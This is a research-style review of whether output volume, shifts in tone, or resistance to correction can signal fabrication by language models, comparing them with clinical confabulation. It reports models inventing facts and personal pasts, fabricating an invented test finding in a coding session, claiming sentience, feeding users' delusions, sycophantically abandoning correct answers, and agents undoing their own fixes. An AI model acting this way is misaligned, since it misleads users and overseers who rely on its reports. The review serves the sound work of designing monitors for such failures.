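Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked three models to describe photographs. When the researchers cropped the pictures to about a third of their area, the models began inventing objects earlier in their descriptions. The same happened when the prompt already described part of the picture and asked for other details. In both conditions the models had fewer real objects left to mention. This fits well with the idea that models invent objects when they run out of real ones, and length alone doesn't easily explain why the inventions came earlier.

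*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to measuring the ratio, but it counts facts rather than words. In the study, language models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic style. Rewrites of replies longer than 600 characters contained about as many facts as the originals, while rewrites of replies under 200 characters contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many, depending on the model. In most models, the share of supported facts was also 12 to 23 percentage points lower for short replies than for long ones. For a Mistral model, it was 65 percent for short replies and 88 percent for long ones.

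Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception. It also expanded the short replies, to 1.45 times their original number of facts, but 90 to 95 percent of its facts had support regardless of reply length. The same amount of expansion can therefore signal fabrication in one model and be nearly harmless in another, so a threshold chosen for one model may not work for another.

### Longer requests with fewer reported errors

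The results in Fujikawa and Sato's *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) seem to contradict the studies of length. They tested a detector on answers to LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers. To get answers of a suitable length, they added a request for about 180 words covering three numbered aspects of the subject. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 83.6 to 12.3 percent for Mistral-Nemo-12B, and from 72.8 to 14.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. When they asked for about 750 words and ten aspects, the answers were around four times as long, but by their counts, the rates were even lower, at 7.0 and 3.6 percent. The rate barely changed for a third model, which was not trained to follow instructions (92.9 to 90.4 percent).

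Besides changing the length, the request told the models to cover several distinct aspects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, dividing a text between topics made it more accurate, but by less than three percentage points, far too little to explain a fall of around 60 or 70. The numbered format may also have led the models to make safer, more general claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that LongFact prompts often produce vague and generic text anyway, and vague text contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

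The labels give further reason for doubt because GPT-5 mini judged each answer as a whole, from its own knowledge and without looking anything up. The biographies in Zhao and colleagues' study had about 60 facts each. If 96.9 percent of facts are right, as in GPT-4o's 500-word descriptions, and errors are independent, about 85 percent of texts with 60 facts contain at least one error. A rate of 3.6 percent for 750-word answers from a smaller model is therefore hard to believe. The judge probably missed many small errors.

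Fujikawa and Sato warn against comparing these rates with those from runs that leave the prompts unchanged. Their result shows that the wording of a request and how someone counts errors can affect the measured rate far more than length does, but it doesn't show that longer answers are more accurate. A monitor that compared sessions with different kinds of request would have the same problem.

### A year of memories from a template

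*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines an extreme case of a long text generated from little evidence. Renze used OpenAI models to draft an autobiography of 366 daily entries, nearly 199,000 words in all. For each entry, the models' documented inputs were a template, two sample days with some personal facts, and a quotation. The models didn't have her memoirs or her other writing, though the original chats may have contained further details.

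A language model later checked the main scene of each entry against two memoirs, a collection of her articles and talks, and other records. It confirmed 12 scenes. The other 354, or 96.7 percent, failed verification:

- 227 placed an unconfirmed scene in a real setting or among real people.
- 108 had no connection to anything in the records.
- 19 contradicted the records, for example by giving her children she doesn't have.

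A scene that failed verification may still be true, because nobody's records cover a whole life. Only the 19 contradicted scenes, 5.2 percent of the total, are demonstrably wrong. The labels also came from a language model, and Renze personally settled only four disputed points. But two more model raters each checked 60 entries and agreed with at least 95 percent of the original decisions on whether a scene was confirmed, though they agreed much less about the other categories. For example, one entry has her working 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a software company where she did work. The original rater found no support for the claim, while both later raters counted it as an unconfirmed detail in a real setting.

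Renze then had newer models rewrite 60 of the entries. With the original inputs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no confirmed scene in 120 attempts. When GPT-5.4 was given relevant excerpts from her records and told to use only confirmed material, ten of 60 scenes passed and the other 50 failed. Because the excerpts and the instruction were added together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

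This is good evidence that asking for detailed memories with almost no source is dangerous, but it doesn't test whether the ratio can signal fabrication. The template required a personal anecdote every day, so the models had to invent one or leave the task unfinished. And because nearly all the entries came from equally thin material, the ratio couldn't have distinguished the 12 correct entries from the rest.

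### Checking whether the evidence makes a difference

A ratio compares how much evidence a model has with how much it writes, but not whether it used the evidence. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, measure that by changing the evidence while keeping the prompt exactly the same. They compare how often the model makes unsupported claims with and without the right evidence:

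Index = (rate without evidence − rate with evidence) ÷ rate without evidence

If a model makes unsupported claims in 80 percent of cases without the evidence and 8 percent with it, its index is 0.9. A second model might refuse to answer most questions when it lacks the evidence, and so make unsupported claims in only 10 percent of those cases. If its rate with the evidence is also 8 percent, its index is just 0.2, although it does as well as the first model with the evidence and much better without it.

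Gonehal and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the content stays the same when the evidence changes. High overlap suggests that the model would have written much the same thing regardless of the evidence. Low overlap together with a low index suggests that the model declines to answer when it lacks evidence.

One study tested four models on summaries of 119 lung cancer cases. When the models had the evidence, between 81.9 and 93.2 percent of their claims were supported, a fairly narrow range. The index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. GPT-5.4-mini scored low because it refused to answer without evidence, leaving only 3.2 percent overlap between the conditions with and without it.

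Gonehal and colleagues say that the index reverses the safety ranking that supported claims alone would give. With evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest support and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest. Without evidence, Gemini 3 made unsupported claims in 91.5 percent of cases, compared with 64.8 percent for Gemini 2.5. Treating the index as a measure of safety is questionable, because a model that invents more without evidence has more room to improve when given it, which raises its index. A doctor who always supplies the records would still do better with the model whose claims have more support.

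The index is more useful as a test of whether a claim depends on its source, which is Bernecker's standard for memory. To test the hospital summary, someone could replace the report with one about another hospital and run the model again. If the 12 percent fall in readmissions reappeared, it couldn't have come from either report unless both contained it. If the model invented a different figure each time, this comparison would miss the problem, and someone would have to look for the figure in the report. Each test needs at least one extra run, so it suits occasional checks better than every turn of a session.

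### A risk factor, not a marker

A high ratio of output to source material is best treated as a risk factor for fabrication. Age is a risk factor for dementia, but a doctor who diagnosed dementia from age alone would usually be wrong. Similarly, a model that has to produce many specific details from little source material is more likely to invent some, but a high ratio doesn't show that it has. A low ratio is even weaker evidence that nothing was invented, because a single made-up figure hardly changes it.

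The clinical evidence also doesn't support treating volume as a marker of fabrication. In Gilboa and colleagues' story-retelling test, the confabulating patients gave about as many details as the others. But there were only four confabulating patients, and they were recalling familiar stories, not expanding thin sources, so this result alone doesn't rule out a link between volume and fabrication in models.

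A confabulation can also be brief. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for the scan. The friend didn't exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Checking the hospital's admissions might have revealed the confabulation, but measuring how much MG said would not have.

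## Does a change of tone or style signal fabrication?

The second proposed signal, a shift in register, works only if fabrication changes the wording. An invented test result in a coding session may read exactly like a real one. Similarly, the radiologist who believed MG heard him tell his story, and nothing in his manner showed that it was false. The signal is appealing because some notorious chatbot transcripts are full of cosmic missions and declarations of love.

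### Turning register into numbers

Register is too broad to measure directly, so a program has to measure narrower features. Each of them can also change for harmless reasons.

| Feature | What a program can measure | Why it may change in a sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Words such as "probably" and "may" | The evidence has improved |
| Concreteness | Names, places, times and sensory details | The user asked for an example |
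| Narrative form | A classifier's estimate that the text tells a story | The user asked what happened |
| First-person claims | Statements about the model's own past, feelings or actions | An agent is reporting its work |
| Grand or intimate wording | Talk of destiny or awakening, praise, endearments | The user is writing a novel |

Models and subjects differ so much that a fixed threshold would be useless. A monitor can instead compare each window of text with the session's own baseline. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) contains a method it could borrow. The study compares passages by models and by people on established dimensions of style, and scales the average difference by how much two consecutive passages of human text normally differ. Adapted to a session, the calculation would be:

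Shift = (feature in this window − baseline average) ÷ usual difference between neighbouring baseline windows

Suppose a model normally uses 14 hedging words per thousand words, and neighbouring windows usually differ by about 3. A window with 5 has a shift of (5 − 14) ÷ 3 = −3, a drop of three times the usual variation. A monitor that tracks many features will flag some large shifts by chance. If each of five features independently raises a false alarm in 1 percent of windows, about 5 percent of windows will have at least one. The baseline also has to come from grounded text, so a session that went wrong in its first few turns has no normal stretch to compare with.

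### What a listener can't hear

Dalla Barba and La Corte argue against judging patients by their manner. They compare the answers two women gave when a doctor asked how their illness had begun. The woman with Korsakoff syndrome said that a sore throat had kept her home from school. The other said that she woke one morning with a strong headache, started throwing up and couldn't keep her eyes open. Both answers are short, specific and ordinary. To identify the false one, a reader has to know that the first woman was 67, and that the second was 33 and had meningitis, which often begins that way.

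Most confabulations pose the same problem for an observer who doesn't know the facts. If they come from the patient's habits, as Dalla Barba and La Corte believe, they sound realistic because they describe things the patient really does.

Acting on a confabulation doesn't make it sound any stranger. Another of their patients, MB, wanted to end a test session because he had to buy clothes at the general store. He tried to leave his hospital room, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs. As written, his story has none of the features Bernecker attributes to confabulations that patients act on, which Bernecker groups with fantastic ones as "patently false, self-contradictory, and bizarre".

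Fantastic confabulations, such as the story of soldiers arriving by helicopter, stand out, but a detector that caught every strange story would still have missed more than 95 percent of the confabulations in Dalla Barba's studies. The idiosyncratic details that Gilboa's patients added to fairy tales were easier to spot because the researchers knew the tales. The closest sign to a change of tone in the clinical studies is the elated mood that Bajo and colleagues observed, but it didn't vary with severity.

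### Liars and people with false memories

Research on healthy people has looked much more closely at wording, but most of it compares truth with lies. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, review four theories of how the two differ:

- **Distancing.** Lying is unpleasant, so liars refer to themselves less and to other people more.
- **Cognitive load.** Inventing a story and keeping it consistent takes effort, so lies are shorter and simpler.
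- **Verifiability.** Liars avoid details that someone could check.
- **Reality monitoring.** Accounts of real events contain more sensations, places, times and feelings, while invented ones contain more reasoning.

The differences are modest. A combined reality-monitoring score has an effect size of 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores follow a normal distribution. People who judge by intuition do little better than chance, but in one study, people told to consider only how detailed a story was reached 59 to 79 percent accuracy.

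The first three theories assume a speaker who knows the truth and wants to hide it. But confabulating patients are sincere, as *Stranger than Fiction* notes, so they have no reason to feel uneasy or to avoid checkable details.

A detector trained on lies might treat specific details as a sign of honesty, even when a model has fabricated them. Loconte and colleagues print two accounts of going to a concert with a boyfriend and friends. The true one names Denver, the Red Rocks venue and the musician Phil Lesh, while the made-up one mentions only a "favorite artist" and an outdoor show. But a model that fabricates a reference often supplies an author, a title and a page number.

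Reality monitoring doesn't assume an intention to deceive, but it's unlikely to transfer well either. A patient's confabulation may contain vivid details from real habits. A model hasn't lived through any of the events it describes, so neither its true accounts nor its false ones come from experience.

Sincere false memories are a better comparison. Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, showed 124 people two videos of the same speaker, one recalling a real emotional event and the other a false memory that researchers had implanted. Viewers correctly classified 61 percent of the false memories, and 53 percent of those about committing a crime, neither reliably better than chance. In a second study, only 32 percent of the people who heard only the audio classified the false memory correctly. That condition is the closest to reading a transcript, but the study had just 82 participants,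 split into three groups.

Other research suggests that implanted memories do differ from real ones on average. According to the review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, many are partial or speculative, and people often doubt them. A stricter definition of a memory lowers the share of participants counted as forming a false one from 47 to 15 percent. Shaw used rich false memories, so both findings can be right, and false memories may be distinguishable from real ones only when they are vague.

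Observers can also read too much into a person's account. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reports a replication of the "lost in the mall" experiment in which trained coders saw a full or partial memory in 35 percent of the accounts of the false event, although only 14 percent of participants said they remembered it.

### Do hallucinations read like stories?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argued that fabricated replies read more like stories. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or not, then applied it to replies in three collections of dialogue. Each reply's score is the classifier's probability that it's a story. The AUROC figures below are estimates from the published averages and spreads, again assuming normal distributions.

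| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, truthful | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and early language models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |

The difference almost disappears in HaluEval, the only collection in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies. There, the cutoff for the top quarter of scores was slightly higher for truthful replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759). In FaithDial, the truthful group also included generic and uncooperative replies, which leave little room for a story. The classifier may therefore have been separating substantial replies from empty ones, much as answer length can separate answers from refusals. Narrative form is at best a weak marker, and these results are very limited evidence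 about current models.

### Drifting out of character

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the personality its developers gave it. Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Drift can evidently happen without a human user whose style the model could copy.

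In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the internal activity of three open models. They had the models play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and compared the average activity for these roles with the activity for the model's usual behaviour. They call the direction of this difference the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on it shows how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

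The tested models then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. They stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A monitor that looks for this drift may therefore miss fabrication in technical work. The invented finding about credentials appeared in a coding session, the kind in which these models drifted least.

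The content of the latest user message also explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A monitor that tracked this position would therefore largely measure what kind of message the user had just sent.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues told the models to play roles such as debugger or economist, and pushed their internal activity away from the assistant end. Without the push, Qwen 3 still gave its name as Qwen. With a moderate push, it invented biographies for its roles. The debugger was Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience, and the economist was born in São Paulo. With a stronger push, the debugger claimed to pray to the god of the code. The invented biographies thus appeared in ordinary professional prose, and the language became strange only with the stronger push. The instruction to play a role surely contributed,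 so the experiment doesn't show how often drift alone leads a model to invent things.

### Invented life stories

Models also invent a past without anyone altering their internal activity. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Jihong Chen (2026) gave a reasoning model messages in which users described something they had lived through and invited it to respond in kind. In about 40 percent of its turns, the model made up its own experiences, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. It still did so in 22 percent of turns when its instructions only described an ordinary assistant. Telling it not to claim a past reduced the rate from 39 to 1 percent, but giving it an unrelated rule did not.

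The model clearly fabricated more when users asked about its own experiences. In an earlier test, users pressed it for support without asking about its experiences, and it invented almost nothing.

A monitor can catch these inventions without a baseline. A language model has no childhood, so any claim to one outside fiction and role-play is false, however it's worded. This check relies on content rather than style, and it doesn't cover every first-person statement. When an agent writes "I ran the test", the statement may well be true, and only a record of the session can show whether it is.

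Jihong Chen also tried to measure intimacy by scoring whether a reply directs users towards other people or presents the model as their only support. Human raters agreed well about extreme replies (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about those in between. Two AI judges did not agree more on the middle replies when they could read the whole conversation. A gradual slide towards intimacy may therefore be hard to measure until it is obvious.

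Once established in a conversation, these attitudes tended to last. Conversations that began with opposite attitudes stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale, even after the original instructions were removed and the users switched to identical neutral messages. The effect reached full size within about six turns. A monitor that compared each window only with the previous one would detect an early shift, then use the new manner as its baseline.

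### The user's style or lost grounding?

In delusional conversations with chatbots, an inappropriate tone and ungrounded claims often seem to occur together. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human raters. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2 percent.

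Some of this clearly followed the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But users' delusional statements fell to about 0.4 times their usual level over the same stretch, so intimate wording and delusional content evidently don't always rise together. There was no comparison group of ordinary users, so we can't tell from the logs how often grand or intimate wording appears in harmless conversations.

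Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 such users to estimate how one delusional message affects later ones. A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, which halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected its later ones less strongly at first, but that effect took two and a half turns to halve and had the largest average influence over whole conversations. These are statistical associations about what the messages endorsed, not how they were written. If style works in the same way, a change in the chatbot's style that continues after the user's style has changed back would be more worrying than a brief echo.

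In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating style from grounding. They gave five models the same 116-turn conversation, in which a researcher had played a man who increasingly believed that reality was a simulation. Human raters scored the models' next replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour. Four of these, including accepting the delusion and adding to it, formed a risk score.

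Across all the replies in the study, neither warmth nor praise consistently rose and fell with risk. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warmest replies after the full conversation (2.80), but its average risk score was only 0.26. A monitor that treated warmth as a warning sign would have flagged Claude while it was urging the man to seek help. GPT-4o was the least warm model overall (1.77) and had a risk score of 1.51.

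The study also includes fabrication in a cold, technical tone. When the user claimed to be an administrator of the simulation, Grok 4.1 Fast answered "Sync verified: 100%", as though it had checked a system. This was its first reply, so there was no earlier style to compare it with. On another prompt, Grok and Gemini 3 Pro both responded to incoherent language with incoherent language, again in their first reply. Nicholls and colleagues mostly collected one reply per prompt, and all the long histories came from a single invented user, so the exact scores matter less than these counterexamples.

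A user's plain wording doesn't rule out a problem either. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote eight pairs of 12-turn conversations on delusional themes and tested eight models on them. The user stated the delusion openly in one version of each pair and hid it behind ordinary-sounding requests in the other. The models were more likely to confirm the delusion when it was hidden. A monitor that relied on dramatic language from the user would have been less likely to flag these disguised conversations, where the models did worse.

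### Shifts with no cause in the task

A change of register deserves more attention when nothing in the session explains it. Suppose that after 40 turns of debugging, a user asks for a rousing speech to launch the product. Grand wording is then part of the job. If the user instead keeps asking terse questions about the code, and the model begins to call a small repair a historic breakthrough, neither the task nor the user's style accounts for the change. A monitor could try to isolate this part:

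Unexplained shift = observed shift − shift expected from the request and the user's recent style

One way to estimate the expected shift is to give the model the same request and source material in a fresh session. If its writing in the long session is very different, that would be a reason to check its recent claims, but it wouldn't show that any of them was false. A close match would be little evidence that the claims are grounded, because the credential report and Grok's "Sync verified" both used the language that their settings called for.

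These studies did not test whether unexplained shifts predict fabrication at all. Sui and colleagues compared style with hallucination, but only in single replies. Lu and colleagues followed models through conversations without checking whether each claim had support, while Mehta and colleagues tracked delusional content without measuring style. A direct test would change the user's style while keeping the documents the same, then remove the documents while keeping the style the same. If the model's register changed only when the user's style did, it would be a marker of the user and not of fabrication. Clinical researchers could run a similar test by asking strangers to compare a true and a false account from the same confabulating patient, as Shaw did with healthy people.

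## Does resistance to correction signal fabrication?

Resistance to correction can be observed only when someone objects to what a model wrote, whereas a program can measure the length and style of the model's output without interrupting it. Resistance still seems worth looking for because some confabulating patients hold on to a false story when everything around them contradicts it. If a model's fabrications were similarly hard to correct, objecting to a claim could help test whether it was fabricated.

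### How patients respond to objections

HW insisted that he had been married for four months. He said that his parents had been at the wedding and were about 95 and 85, though both had died years before, in their seventies. He defended his story with secondary confabulations, such as saying that his grown-up children were adopted.

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease. Pictures of cities around the world prompted her to talk about trips she had never made. When doctors asked about the discrepancies, she gave plausible explanations, including reasons why she had no photographs of the trips. Such a story is hard to disprove because it already accounts for the missing evidence.

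But many patients don't resist correction. Moscovitch writes that patients told the truth either cling to their story or readily abandon it in deference to the examiner, and seem indifferent either way. In his experience, they become stubborn only when they are trying to act on the false idea. A test based on resistance would miss the patients who give in, some of whom may be agreeing only out of politeness.

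Such a test would also raise false alarms about people without brain damage. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people whether it was wrong for an adult brother and sister to have sex once. In the scenario, the siblings used two forms of contraception and felt closer afterwards. Some participants still defended their judgement by arguing that there might be inbreeding or that the relationship would suffer, although the scenario ruled out both.

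### A trial of systematic feedback

In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing patients the evidence could correct their confabulations. All 20 patients had acted on false ideas. Ten received nine sessions of treatment over three weeks, while the other ten waited.

In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures of objects, short news stories or family photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again after ten minutes. After each attempt, the therapist pointed out every error and showed the original items again. The therapist also told the patient that giving no answer was better than guessing.

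Triviño and colleagues tested both groups before and after the three weeks, with new material and no feedback. The table shows average scores.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients got nearly twice as many answers right as before and gave no answer about as often, so they didn't improve simply by saying less. Nine of the ten also stopped acting on false ideas, and the tenth acted on them only occasionally, while all ten waiting patients still did so every day.

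The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because patients weren't assigned at random. A neuropsychologist assigned them in sequence at first, and later put those from the city of Granada on the waiting list and those from other towns in the treatment group. The groups were small, the therapist knew which group each patient was in, and the waiting patients received no comparable attention. The researchers also analysed the results from six patients per group before recruiting the rest. Still, a patient's home town is unlikely to explain a fall of almost three quarters. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their confabulations also fell, to an average of 11.0.

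This evidence is strong enough to rule out the claim that confabulating patients can't be corrected. These patients had been confabulating for at least three months, despite frequent arguments with their families. Triviño and colleagues suggest that relatives rarely have conclusive evidence to show, that patients answer them with secondary claims, and that patients may trust a therapist more. In the sessions, the therapist always had the original picture or text at hand. Whether a patient resists correction therefore depends partly on who objects and what evidence they can show.

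The trial doesn't show whether HW would have accepted his real wedding date. It measured new errors on new material, so the patients had become more careful in general, which is different from giving up a particular belief. Half the patients had had strokes on the right side of the brain, and only three had the type of aneurysm common among Schnider's patients.

### When an expected result stops coming

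Schnider's group has used reversal learning to study a more specific failure. In a reversal learning task, a person learns which of two cues leads to a result, then has to switch when that cue stops working. The task with two faces and a black disk was an example. The patients who kept choosing the old face after the disk failed to appear had learned the original rule as well as the others had.

*Disorientation, confabulation, and extinction capacity* (Nahum and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study, tested 25 patients with severe amnesia, orbitofrontal damage or both on a task of this kind. Their ability to abandon the old choice accounted for 66 percent of the variation in how well oriented they were, compared with 17 percent for their ability to learn the rule. Only the ability to abandon the old choice distinguished the five patients who acted on confabulations from the rest.

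Whether a result counts as missing depends on what the person expected. Habiby Alaoui, Adam-Darqué and Schnider (2022), in *Flexible adjustment of anticipations in human outcome processing*, had 22 healthy people look for a drawing behind one of two coloured squares. If they found a similar hat, they had to switch squares when the instruction was to find "this hat", but it counted as a success when the instruction was to find "a hat". Within about a quarter of a second, their brain activity depended on the instruction rather than on how similar the hats looked.

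Objections to a model's claims need the same precision. The empty test session contradicted the model's claim to have observed a credential mix-up, but not the weaker claim that one was possible.

Patients in both the reversal task and the feedback trial had acted on false ideas, but they received different kinds of evidence, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. In the reversal task, the evidence is that something fails to happen, and patients could miss this yet still learn when the therapist in Granada explicitly pointed out each error and showed them the right answer. This is only a possible explanation, because Triviño and colleagues didn't give their patients a reversal task.

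Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017), in *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, limit the reversal finding to patients who act on confabulations after sudden, localized brain damage. They exclude other forms of confabulation and degenerative dementia, so the finding can't explain A.R.'s excuses about her photographs.

### Yielding and self-correction

Language models often have the opposite problem from HW and give up correct answers because a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users whether or not they are right. An objection may also prompt a model to find a real mistake, and counting only the correct answers it abandons leaves those cases out.

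In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) counted both. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the same reply each time: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The results depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 exam questions from many subjects.

| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
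|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

The objection contains no new information, so the corrections are self-corrections. With more room to reason, the model found many more of its own errors. Whether asking helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

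Here *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. The change is positive only if *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), which is 76 percent in this case. If the initial accuracy had been higher than that, with the same two rates, the question would have lowered accuracy.

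Making a model less likely to change its answers isn't a solution either. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity until the model no longer abandoned any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. Lee used a version of the test that left no room for reasoning, where the two behaviours are hardest to separate.

Models can change an answer without correcting it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) tested how models respond to repeated requests for clarification. DeepSeek kept only 57 to 69 percent of its right answers, depending on the type of request. When Claude had answered an answerable question wrongly, it kept the wrong answer in 57 to 59 percent of cases, corrected it in 12 to 24 percent, and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 20 to 29 percent.

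Polite wording makes the responses harder to score. OLMo 2, another of Lee's models, opened 80 percent of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20 percent of its correct answers on the same questions. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when the user is wrong, models tend to object indirectly and mix in affirmation, which may leave the mistake uncorrected. A monitor therefore has to compare the model's claims before and after an objection rather than rely on apologies.

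### First answers and new evidence

Models can also stick to an earlier answer, particularly when they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They then told it how accurate a second, fictitious model was and, in some conditions, what that model had answered. Gemma changed its answer 32.5 percent of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1 percent of the time when it was visible.

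Part of this difference is chance, because a model that can't see its first answer is answering again. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it. In an ordinary session, the model's earlier answers are visible for as long as they stay in the context window, so some tendency to keep them is normal, whether they are true or false. The same model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it, compared with an ideal calculation, so a model that favors its earlier answers can still change them too easily when someone disagrees.

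Supplying the true answer corrects errors much more often than pressure does. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 trivia questions that a small Qwen model had answered wrongly and still got wrong when challenged once. Continued pressing had corrected only three by the tenth turn, and asking again in a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the true answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. The selection of errors that had already survived a challenge helps explain why pressure achieved so much less than in Lee's study. The success of the true answer doesn't by itself show that the model recognized it as true, since a model that accepts any answer it is given would do as well.

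Feedback adds less when a model can find the problem itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of problems fixed in naturalistic examples from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. Even good feedback often fails, and the reason is unclear. *Feedback Friction* (2025) ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, and found only remedies that helped modestly.

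### Corrections that lapse

Even after a model accepts a correction, its mistaken assumption can still shape its work. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

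The test used Gemini 2.5 models on writing, planning and coding tasks. When the ambiguous request came first and the clarification later, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 42.8 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent when the clarification came first. Traces of the rejected interpretation were about twice as common in coding as in writing, probably because an early assumption can shape a whole program. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, so the exact rates may be unreliable. Telling the model explicitly to discard the old interpretation reduced the traces.

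AI agents can undo corrections they have already made. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 mistakes that agents had made during tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had other models continue from there. In one group of tasks, telling the model that it had made an error, or even where, made almost no difference. Giving it instructions for repairing the error raised the number of runs that corrected it from 10 to 70 out of 228. But of 57 such corrections by models with downloadable weights, the agents had undone ten by the end.

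These mistakes were wrong actions rather than invented claims. Failure to fix them isn't always resistance, since Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 could not be undone with the available tools. A monitor that treated every uncorrected error as resistance would misjudge those cases.

A false claim can also return through saved notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examined agents that store false claims and use them in later chats. Editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation. Two turns of editing reduced later failures from 35.3 to 29.9 percent in one agent system and from 36.5 to 30.9 percent in another, although about three quarters of the false claims remained in the notes.

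### Measuring both sides

A model that never changes its mind and a model that always does both lack correctability. A useful measure has to count how often a model gives up false claims for a good reason and subtract how often it gives up true ones for no reason:

Correctability = share of false claims revised after valid evidence − share of true claims revised after bare contradiction

The following figures are made up for illustration. Suppose a tester challenges two models on 100 false claims and 100 true ones each.

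| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims revised after valid evidence | 90 | 70 |
| True claims revised after bare contradiction | 80 | 10 |
| Correctability | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Model A looks better if the tester counts only accepted corrections, but it revises almost as readily when the user merely insists as when the user gives evidence. Model B misses more corrections but is much more useful. If we treat each revision as an alarm that the claim is false, the score equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A model that never revises and a model that always revises both score zero, so a tester should always report the two rates as well.

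The test needs two more controls. One is to contradict false claims without giving evidence, because a model may find the error on its own, as Qwen3-4B often did. The other is to present convincing but false evidence against true claims, to see whether the model accepts anything that looks like a document. A revision should count only if it appears in the finished work and remains there several turns later.

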